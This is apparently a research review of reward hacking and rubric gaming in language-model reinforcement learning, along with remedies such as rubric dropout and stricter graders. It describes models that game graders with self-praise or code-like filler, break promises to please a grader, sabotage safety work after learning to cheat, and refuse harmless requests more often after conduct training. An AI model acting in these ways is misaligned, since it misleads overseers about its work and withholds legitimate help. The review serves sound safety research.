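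The paired experiments are the strongest evidence that training was responsible. Models trained on the same choices with opposite rewards produced opposing arguments, and each model's arguments contradicted the principles it had been given. A policy trained with a reward that favors refusal might similarly generate arguments that a harmless question is dangerous, even when the operator has told it to answer.

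Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rated the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). Its rating was within one point of a researcher's on 46 of 50 examples from one experiment. But the ratings closely tracked disobedience, so Gemini may partly have been penalizing the conclusion instead of the argument.

The main test also made rationalization easier, because the prompt asked the model to say which answer it thought was right before considering the principles. When Howe and Carroll simply told the models to follow the principles, the models complied more often and motivated reasoning increased less steadily. Rewarding trustworthy reasoning is not a simple fix, because scoring the reasoning text can make it less informative.

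Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once, on one small model, using about 60 test prompts. Every training example rewarded the behavior that the principles later prohibited. They leave open whether a model would learn the same habit if only 5% of the examples rewarded that behavior.

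## Whether a rewarded habit stays where it was taught

A model that learns to game one reward may carry the habit, or something broader, into other tasks. ChatGPT's goblin metaphors spread beyond its Nerdy personality, but they were mostly a nuisance. More seriously, models rewarded for cheating in experiments have become deceptive in other tasks. Researchers have also found that rewarding good conduct in one field can improve it in others.

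### Traits that spread without being rewarded

Training can strengthen a trait that no rule mentions. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how this happens using the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait's average changes between generations. In its simplest form, the change is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z),

where z measures the trait in each reply, z̄ is its average, and w is the factor by which training multiplies that reply's probability.

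Suppose 20% of a policy's replies end by thanking the user. The reward is 1 for a correct reply and 0 otherwise, but 70% of the replies with thanks are correct, compared with 50% of the others, so the average reward is 0.54. If a training step multiplies each reply's probability by 1 plus its reward minus that average, replies with thanks become 16% more likely on average, and their share rises to 23.2%. Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on language models trained with GRPO, and its estimates closely followed the measured changes.

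The equation explains why a trait grows on training prompts where it accompanies reward, but it doesn't predict what the model will do on other prompts. That depends on how much the updates carry over.

### From cheating on code to wider misbehavior

The best-known experiment on harmful spread comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, summarizes it. The Anthropic researchers first trained models on factual text about reward hacks, then applied reinforcement learning in environments that rewarded those hacks. The models reliably learned to cheat. At about the same point in training, they began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety work.

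The planted knowledge made the hacks easier to find than they might be in an ordinary run, so the experiment is better evidence of what can happen after a model learns to cheat than of how often models learn to cheat during training.

*School of Reward Hacks* (2025), by Taylor and colleagues, is more relevant to tone because it used harmless hacks, some on open-ended writing tasks. But it taught them through fine-tuning on example answers, not reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether a policy would discover such hacks under a keyword reward.

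*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes shortcuts that models learned in four controlled environments. Models copied text to score better on automatic metrics, overstated their confidence, appeared safe only in test-like situations, or changed a score field they could edit. In some cases, the usual performance score stayed level or rose as models used the shortcut more. Some shortcuts spread through further training or became harder to remove. This is a reason to catch a copying habit early, but a persistent shortcut is much less alarming than a model that starts sabotaging its developers' work.

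### Asking for the bad behavior during training

MacDiarmid and colleagues reduced the wider misbehavior with a form of inoculation, in which the training prompt asks for the unwanted behavior. The idea is that the model then learns to behave that way when asked rather than by default.

In a harmless example from *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on replies that were both in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts asked for Spanish, the model became very likely to use capitals in English when tested with a neutral prompt, while its tendency to answer in Spanish soon levelled off. When the training prompts asked for capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish rather than to use capitals.

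These results suggest that how far a habit spreads depends partly on what the prompt appeared to allow. Rewarding a model for cheating after it was told to solve the task honestly also reinforces disobedience, unlike rewarding a cheat that the prompt permits. But a developer has to know which behavior to name in the prompt, and a reward for tone may reinforce a behavior that nobody has noticed.

### Rewarding good conduct

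Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI asked whether good conduct could spread in the same way. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and care about irreversible risks. A language model wrote realistic conversations that tested each trait in 12 fields, such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response and a list of failures to avoid.

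In one example, a user is writing about turmeric as a treatment for Crohn's disease and can't find a clinical trial that the model cited earlier. The criteria require the model to retract the claim clearly, avoid inventing citations, separate evidence on Crohn's from evidence on ulcerative colitis, and offer only checkable claims. A model can't meet all of these criteria just by apologizing or adding a general disclaimer.

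These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data, and the rest was ordinary training tasks. A comparison model was trained with the same amount of computation on ordinary tasks alone. On new conversations testing seven of the trained traits, the model trained on good conduct scored 0.607 on average, compared with 0.406 for the comparison model.

The more important tests were ones Jagadeesh and colleagues had not built for this training. They covered deception, reward hacking, safety and health. The last column counts the differences that were statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests.

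| Conduct training | Tests | Better than comparison | Average gain | Significantly better / worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 fields | 53 outside evaluations | 44 | 9.1 points | 30 / 3 |
| Health only | 19 evaluations outside health | 17 | 11.3 points | 14 / 1 |

The second row is the better test of generalization because the conduct training and the evaluations covered different subjects. On programming tasks designed to detect reward hacking, the health-trained model scored 0.400 and the comparison model 0.136, where a higher score means less cheating. The researchers also ran the reverse experiment, removing all health and science conversations from the conduct data, and the model still improved on health evaluations.

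Another control used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. It did not significantly improve results on any of ten representative evaluations, while the conduct reward improved results on seven. The benefit therefore came from what the criteria rewarded, not from the extra conversations.

### More refusals and other possible explanations

Conduct training also made the model refuse more often, with refusals on the alignment evaluations rising from 13.2% to 23.9%. Refusing could be appropriate when the test request is harmful, but refusals in everyday chat also rose, from 1.5% to 2.7%. That is roughly one more refusal in every 80 conversations, and some of those requests may have deserved an answer.

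Refusals don't explain most of the improvement. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept only the cases that neither model refused, conduct training improved results on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A model might also behave better because it recognizes a test. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used data from real use of OpenAI's products, and the conduct-trained model did better on 14 of them. Its average gain on those 16 was 3.6 points, which implies a gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37. Recognizing tests could explain part of that difference, but the model may also have had less room to improve on the real conversations.

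The evaluations are independent of the training in that they use different tasks and graders, but they are weaker evidence than a blind comparison by people. Scores improved on HealthBench, among others, but Mahmoud and colleagues found that higher scores on medical rubrics don't guarantee better answers.

Some of the gains may also reflect chance differences between training runs. The reported error bars measure variation between test samples, not between repeated runs. The conduct-trained model scored 7.1 points higher on a software engineering benchmark, although its extra conversations were not programming exercises. Better conduct could help with programming, but a difference that large would be more convincing if it appeared in several runs.

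Samyani and Jozdien (2026) provide some independent confirmation in *Beneficial Trait RL*. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, for 100 steps of GRPO on data they built themselves. Good conduct again carried over to new fields and to alignment benchmarks. Two other open models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough for those models, and that newer models have less room to improve.

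### Good conduct under pressure

OpenAI's conduct-trained model also got worse by a smaller amount when a prompt told it to behave badly. An instruction to act as a bad medical adviser lowered the comparison model's average on five health evaluations from 0.395 to 0.144, while the conduct-trained model's average fell from 0.455 to 0.336. Both models responded about equally well to an instruction to be a careful adviser, so the conduct-trained model had not simply become less responsive to instructions.

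Jagadeesh and colleagues then fine-tuned models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. The conduct-trained model still became much worse on health questions, but its score on a broader misalignment test fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model without reinforcement learning. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison can't separate the effect of the conduct reward from that of reinforcement learning in general.

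### Learning to please the grader

A model that keeps its promises during training might have learned to keep promises or to do whatever it expects the grader to reward, and both would earn the same score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the extent to which a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader wants.

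1. A language model writes thousands of news articles, memos and other documents about a fictional world. In one set, the grader favors a behavior and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, opposes it. The second set reverses their preferences.
2. Researchers train one copy of the model being tested on each set. The documents describe what the authorities prefer, without showing how AI models respond.
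3. Both copies perform the same tasks, and the researchers compare how often the behavior appears.

The documents must describe the grader and users as wanting different things, because a model that learned only the grader's preference might reasonably assume that users shared it. The researchers trained these beliefs into the model because a model that read them in a prompt might suspect a test. In one transcript, a model sided with users because it expected graders to reward that choice.

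If R₁ is the rate of the behavior when the grader favors it and R₂ the rate when the grader opposes it, the measure is

Δ = log[R₁/(1 − R₁)] − log[R₂/(1 − R₂)].

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. Log odds make changes easier to compare when a behavior starts out very rare or very common. Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right authority each time on short Python tasks.

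They then applied it to intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. One test forced the model to choose between completing a coding task and keeping an explicit promise. These are the rates at which the model broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
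| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

Δ is about 0.75 for the earlier version and 4.2 for the later one. In each case, the documents stated that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded, so the later version usually followed the grader rather than its developer.

The later version already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behavior more, bringing the rate down to 9%. A reward for honesty might therefore make a model behave honestly only while it expects a grader to reward it.

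The o3 versions also sided with the grader more as training went on when the choice was only about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. This trend held on average across 14 coding evaluations, but its strength varied. When the documents described a disagreement that did not involve the grader, the model's preferences changed little over the run.

Training a model to hack rewards had a similar effect. The original gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version trained to hack rewards shifted by 86. This suggests that such training can make a model follow graders more generally, even on harmless choices of style.

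### Why more varied training may not help

Training on more varied prompts is a natural remedy for a stock phrase, since a smaller share of the prompts will reward it. But variety may also favor reward-seeking, because working out what the grader rewards can earn reward in every environment, while a trick specific to one environment earns reward only there.

*Physics of RL* explores this idea in a mathematical toy model, where enough variety in the training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant even if it is very rare at the start. The variety needed follows roughly a power law in the reasoning's starting probability, since plotting one against the other on logarithmic scales gives a nearly straight line.

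Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a more general framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. Most arguments about how traits spread have been qualitative, and the researchers want measurements that can test them. They have checked the framework on language models. It could help show whether variety favors reward-seeking in real training as it does in the toy model.

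RLVR does not always lead to reward-seeking, however. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the o3 result on the open model Olmo 3, using versions from before and after RLVR, but did not find the effect. The o3 result might depend on the model's size, its training tasks or the amount of reinforcement learning, and a comparison of two model families can't separate these causes.

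### How much a stylistic habit is likely to teach

None of this evidence shows that a verbal tic leads to serious misconduct. OpenAI's creature words spread only as a verbal habit. Zhang's leaky tests rewarded buggy programs, but those programs did not become more common. The most worrying results come from models that learned to cheat, and one of the strongest depended on giving the model knowledge of how to cheat.

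Anthropic's *Persona Selection Model* (2026) offers one explanation for this difference. As Jagadeesh and colleagues summarize it, a model can imitate many characters, and later training selects and refines the one that answers as the assistant. Learning to sabotage a test fits a dishonest character, but learning to open with "Certainly!" fits an honest one just as well, so the second habit should do little to change the model's behavior elsewhere. The inoculation results fit this account, because a model that cheats with permission need not be dishonest.

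If the account is right, the risk of rewarding a habit depends more on what the habit implies than on how small it looks. An invented citation may be only one line in a long answer, but rewarding it favors deceiving the reader. So does rewarding a false claim to have met a rubric or followed every instruction. Rewarding unnecessary apologies would be less risky, because they are annoying but usually don't deceive anyone.

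A developer can look for either kind of spread by training two copies of a model on the same prompts, using the suspected reward for only one, and comparing them on unrelated tasks. OpenAI's helpfulness control worked this way. The test should include tasks where the model has no reason to expect a grader, because a reward-seeking model could pass any task it expects to be graded on.

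## Changes to rubrics and graders that reduce gaming

Gaming is easiest to contain if training never rewards it. Mahmoud and colleagues found that a stronger grader reduced gaming on medical and science questions. Researchers have also tried changing which criteria count, what information the grader receives and whether the rubric stays fixed. These changes have usually slowed gaming without ending it, and most of the tests covered medicine, science or instruction following.

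### Scoring a random part of the rubric

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rubric Dropout* that a fixed rubric is easy to exploit. For example, a policy that opens every answer with a bulleted summary meets the criterion "well-organized" on every prompt, whatever the answer contains. To prevent this, they score a different part of the rubric at each step.

1. The policy writes 16 responses to a prompt, and the grader applies the whole rubric to each.
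2. The trainer drops a random share f of the criteria, always keeping at least three.
3. The trainer scores all 16 responses on the criteria that remain, so that GRPO compares them by the same standard.
4. At the next step, the trainer draws a new subset.

A template still earns points whenever its criterion stays in. If the trainer drops each criterion independently, every response's lead over its group shrinks on average by the same factor, 1 − f, which GRPO's later division by the spread of scores removes. What remains is added noise. The variance of a response's lead is

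f(1 − f) Σ wₖ² δₖ²,

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k and δₖ is how far the response is above or below the group's average on it. Suppose one response leads by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four. With half the criteria dropped, both lead by 2 points on average, but the variance is 4 for the first and 1 for the second. Noisier updates may slow the learning of tricks that depend on one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

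They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science rubrics that averaged nearly 30 criteria each. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and an independent judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to separate test questions. Without dropout, the largest model's medical score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 percentage points.

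These are Claude's average scores late in training, from step 400 to step 600.

| Model size and subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
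| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropping half the criteria left most of the gaming in place. For the largest model, the average gap between the graders fell from 40.3 to 38.4 points in medicine and from 37.2 to 29.5 in science. Dropout did little to raise the best score a run reached, and mainly softened the decline afterward. In science, the largest model peaked at 67.5 without dropout, so stopping training there would have beaten the late dropout scores by about ten points. But a developer can find that peak only with an independent judge or a substitute such as the self-internalization gap.

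Chance may explain some of the smaller gains, because Yang and colleagues ran almost every setting only once. The exception was the 4-billion-parameter medical model with half the criteria dropped. Its first run, shown in the table, scored 26.2, and its second scored 23.1, slightly below the model trained without dropout.

On the largest medical model, dropping between 20% and 50% of the criteria gave scores of 28.5 to 30.1 late in training. Dropping 60% lowered the score to 27.7, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes a good answer. Giving extra weight to the criteria that best separated the responses scored 27.0, which was worse than no remedy. The extra weight may have put more pressure on the criteria the policy was learning to game.

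Rubrics often state the same requirement several times. If three criteria reward the same thing and the trainer drops each one independently 50% of the time, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, which raises that figure to 50%. Yang and colleagues report gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout. The 2.8-point gain again comes from the 4-billion-parameter medical model, where they compared only the later run of each method. Averaging both runs reduces that gain to less than one point.

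Dropout hardly improved results on the criteria closest to tone and honesty. At step 600, according to Claude, the largest model met 35.4% of the medical communication criteria without dropout and 35.9% with half the criteria dropped. It met 0.5% of the science criteria on citations in both cases.

Dropping criteria could be dangerous when training refusals, because a detailed harmful answer could outscore a safe one whenever the criterion against harmful content is dropped. Yang and colleagues suggest exempting criteria that must always count, but have not tested this. Dropout also does not protect against a sentence that misleads the grader about every criterion, because that sentence raises the score whichever criteria remain.

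### Programs, hidden answers and essential criteria

In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed how the grader applies each criterion. They designed the method, RLR³, for questions about images. When a criterion concerns a definite value, such as a number or a time, a language model copies the value from the response and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model never receives the correct value, since it might copy that instead. For other criteria, a language model judges the response against a reference text. It doesn't receive the image, because it might credit the response for an answer it worked out itself.

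RLR³ combines the scores in layers. A response scores 0 if it fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. Otherwise, it receives the weighted sum of all its scores. In the earlier example about sodium bicarbonate, an answer without a safe dose scored 0.81 under a weighted sum, but it would score 0 here. However, if every response in a group fails an essential criterion, the group provides no training signal.

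To test the grader, Yu and colleagues wrote 1,000 faulty responses of four kinds. The table shows how often the grader gave them undeserved credit.

| Setup | No final answer | Irrelevant | Plausible but wrong | Designed to mislead the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 11.5% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Image visible | 14.1% | 2.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Correct values visible | 15.7% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
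| No program check | 15.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

On ordinary responses, all four setups were about 95% accurate, so a standard accuracy test would have missed these differences. Even the full method often accepted responses designed to mislead it. On those responses, its error rate was higher for criteria checked by a program (21.4%) than for criteria judged by a language model (13.7%). The program can compare only the value that the language model extracts, and a misleading response can cause the model to extract the wrong value.

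Yu and colleagues then trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model on three datasets. Its average over 15 benchmarks rose from 73.5 to between 77.7 and 78.2, compared with 76.4 to 77.4 when the reward checked only the final answer. The rubrics, the hidden information and the layered scoring changed together, so we can't tell from this comparison which of them helped.

RLR³ could suit some parts of honesty. A language model could extract each citation from an answer, and a program could look it up. The model could also extract the rule that a refusal cites, and the program could search for it in the operator's policy. This method would not work for condescension, which has no comparable value to extract.

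### Rewriting the rubric during training

A rubric written in advance can't anticipate every fault that training will produce. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, therefore add criteria at every training step. The current policy and an earlier version of it each write eight answers to a prompt. Another model, o3-mini, compares the answers in pairs and turns differences that the rubric misses into new weighted criteria. It then removes duplicates, leaving about eight new criteria to use alongside the human-written ones for that step.

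For a prompt on how to test for carbon dioxide, one rubric gives 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility scores the same as one that notes the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Comparing the two answers can turn that difference into a criterion.

Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on AlpacaEval, where its win rate rose from 30.0% to 46.4% with human-written rubrics and to 55.0% with the added criteria. Much of this gain came from longer answers. Adjusted for length, the three rates were 28.2%, 28.0% and 30.4%. Adding one fixed list of general requirements to every rubric gave a length-adjusted rate of 30.3% but did worse on the study's other tests.

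Some of the new criteria targeted gaming, including one against listing too many items. But the tests measured answer quality, not how much false credit the policy received, so they are only indirect evidence that gaming declined.

Rezaei and colleagues also prove a limit on the harm done by missing criteria. If g_true is the update that a complete rubric would produce and g_rubric is the actual one, then

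‖g_true − g_rubric‖ ≤ C · (total weight of the missing criteria),

where C depends on how sensitive the policy's output probabilities are to its parameters. Halving the missing weight therefore halves the maximum error. The proof assumes that the grader applies the listed criteria correctly, so it doesn't cover the false credit that Mahmoud and colleagues measured. A new criterion that the grader often misapplies could make training worse.

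*DR Tulu* uses evolving rubrics to train research agents. Under its instructions, the agent must mark each claim with the identifier of the search result that supports it, and must never invent an identifier. A program can confirm that the identifier exists, but not that the search result supports the claim.

Shan and Shao warn that when the rubric and policy adapt to each other, they can form a feedback loop in which the criteria drift. *AMARIS* guards against this by fixing some criteria permanently and letting a language model revise only the others. Its instructions also cap the total reward, discourage large changes while training is going well, and call for a record of lessons learned. The sample lesson, about tone, is that a criterion for wit is "prone to sarcasm hacks".

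### Criteria against known tricks

In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions. In early runs, the model added claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which misled the grader into giving higher scores. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) had a similar problem in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*. According to Rezaei and colleagues, an answer might include a claim that its advice was the most relevant, and the grader would often accept it.

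He et al. added two criteria to every rubric. One requires the response to be free of odd artifacts such as long self-evaluations, and the other requires its last sentence to be complete. A response earns 1 point if it meets every criterion and nothing otherwise, so the policy loses the whole reward if the grader notices a long self-evaluation. If the reward were a sum of 20 equally weighted criteria, the policy would lose only a twentieth of it, and could make up the loss by misleading the grader about the other criteria.

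The researchers report that the new criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments, but they support this with examples rather than counts. They had also trained the grader on human judgments, which raised its agreement with people from an F1 score of 0.515 to 0.728, so the better grader may explain part of the improvement.

The model's score on the benchmark rose from 51.4% to 58.1% when training rewarded only responses that met every criterion. Rewarding the share of criteria met gave only 53.6%. The benchmark also counts a response only if it meets every criterion, which favors training with the stricter reward.

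*GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that operate simulated phone apps. A program checks exact details, such as which email the agent answered, and a language model checks the wording of messages. During reinforcement learning on search tasks, where a correct solution needs only one checked action, the agent learned to trick the grader by filling its message with increasingly complex code-like text. In one case, it had to find the contact who shared the most calendar events with the user. The grader accepted a message made up of convoluted if-then conditions that gave no answer.

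Froger and colleagues added a general check on message style, which stopped the trick and prevented further hacking in their follow-up experiments. They also tested the checker by altering correct action sequences in known ways, but they note that this test catches only behaviors someone has anticipated. The checker agreed with people on 98% of 450 hand-labeled runs, compared with 72% for a language model alone. Agents using various models produced those runs, and a policy trained against the checker could still find errors that those runs didn't reveal.

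### What each remedy requires

A criterion against a trick is easy to add, but someone has to discover the trick first. An agent that searches training logs, like the one in the planted-preference experiments, could help find it.

| Remedy | What the developer needs | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric Dropout | Rubrics with many criteria | Medicine and science |
| RLR³ | Values that a program can check, and a reliable model to extract them | Questions about images |
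| Criteria added during training | A capable model to compare answers at every step | General requests and science |
| Criteria against known tricks | A known trick that the grader can recognize | Instruction following |
| GAIA2's style check | A known trick that the grader can recognize | Tasks in phone apps |
| Audits of accepted responses | People or an exact test to label the responses | Rewriting strings of digits |

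Rubric Dropout is the easiest of these changes to try because it is the only one that doesn't require identifying a failure first, a better grader or a human audit. Its benefits were modest, however. CALIF and mixed rewards address answers that meet formatting constraints but lack useful content. They need a base model that already answers well or a second measure of quality.

None of these experiments isolated refusal, honesty or tone. AdvancedIF comes closest for tone, because its instructions cover tone and style, and some of its system prompts set a voice or safety rules. The score on system prompts rose from 42.4% to 51.5%, the largest gain among the benchmark's three categories, but that score combines tone and safety with other instructions. Huang and colleagues report gains in creativity and writing from training with thousands of rubrics, but those gains don't show whether their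 model became less prone to flattery.

*RUBAS* compared agent-safety rubrics on 200 training examples and found that versions revised by people were generally stricter than those written by language models. Human revision can therefore correct lenient criteria, but a stricter safety rubric could also increase over-refusal, so a developer would need to test it on harmless requests.

For these behaviors, the most practical remedy to try first may be rubric criteria that penalize tricks developers already know about, such as stock apologies, reflexive hedges and flattery. A grader can recognize the obvious cases.

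### Does finite evaluation always leave something to exploit?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that no such remedy can completely succeed. In their model, a policy divides a limited amount of effort among several qualities, such as accuracy, brevity and warmth, and the evaluation measures only some of them. The designers value quality i at wᵢ, and the evaluation rewards it at rᵢ. The policy acts as if its weights were

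- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a measured quality;
- (1 − λ)wᵢ for an unmeasured one.

Here λ ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when the evaluation influences the policy's behavior more. More effort improves each quality, with diminishing returns. Wang and Huang prove that the policy then puts less than the ideal effort into unmeasured qualities and falls short of the best possible result.

However, the loss may be small. Suppose two qualities matter equally, each grows with the square root of effort, and the evaluation measures only one of them but weights it correctly. When λ is 0.5, the policy puts 80% of its effort into the measured quality instead of 50%, and loses about 5% of the achievable value. When λ is 0.9, it puts 99% of its effort there and loses about 23%.

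Besides finite evaluation, the proof also assumes that some qualities earn no reward at all. In the same example, a grader that accurately scored the sum of both qualities would lead the policy to the ideal split, even though Wang and Huang would count that score as only one dimension. The obstacle is that graders omit or misjudge things that matter, and developers can reduce those omissions and errors.

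A policy can also fall short of the ideal without getting worse during training. Yang and colleagues' policies improved for about 200 steps before they declined, and the theorem doesn't distinguish those two periods. Skalse and colleagues also prove that when policies are limited to a finite set, non-trivial unhackable pairs of rewards always exist, but a simplified version of a particular reward is unhackable only under certain conditions.

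The idea that effort is limited applies poorly to tone, because leaving out flattery takes no effort away from accuracy. Wang and Huang accept that work on a measured quality can also improve an unmeasured one, but argue that this only reduces the problem. This spillover can be substantial. In OpenAI's experiments, rewarding good conduct on health questions also improved conduct in other fields.

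Their argument has more force for agents with many tools. With T tools, they assume at least

T + αT(T − 1)/2

qualities to evaluate, where α is the share of tool pairs that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools produce 55 qualities, and the 101 tools in GAIA2 produce 5,151. Unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools, the share of qualities measured approaches zero. GAIA2's checker avoids listing every pair by comparing the agent's changes with those a person planned for the task. That works only when someone can specify the right result in advance.

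Wang and Huang's theorem assumes that graders score the measured qualities correctly, but self-praise and code-like text earned rewards because graders misjudged them. Wang and Huang address this problem in a separate conjecture, not yet fully proved, that above some level of ability a policy gains more by making its output harder to evaluate than by improving it. The GAIA2 agent's code-like messages fit that description, although a single style check stopped them.
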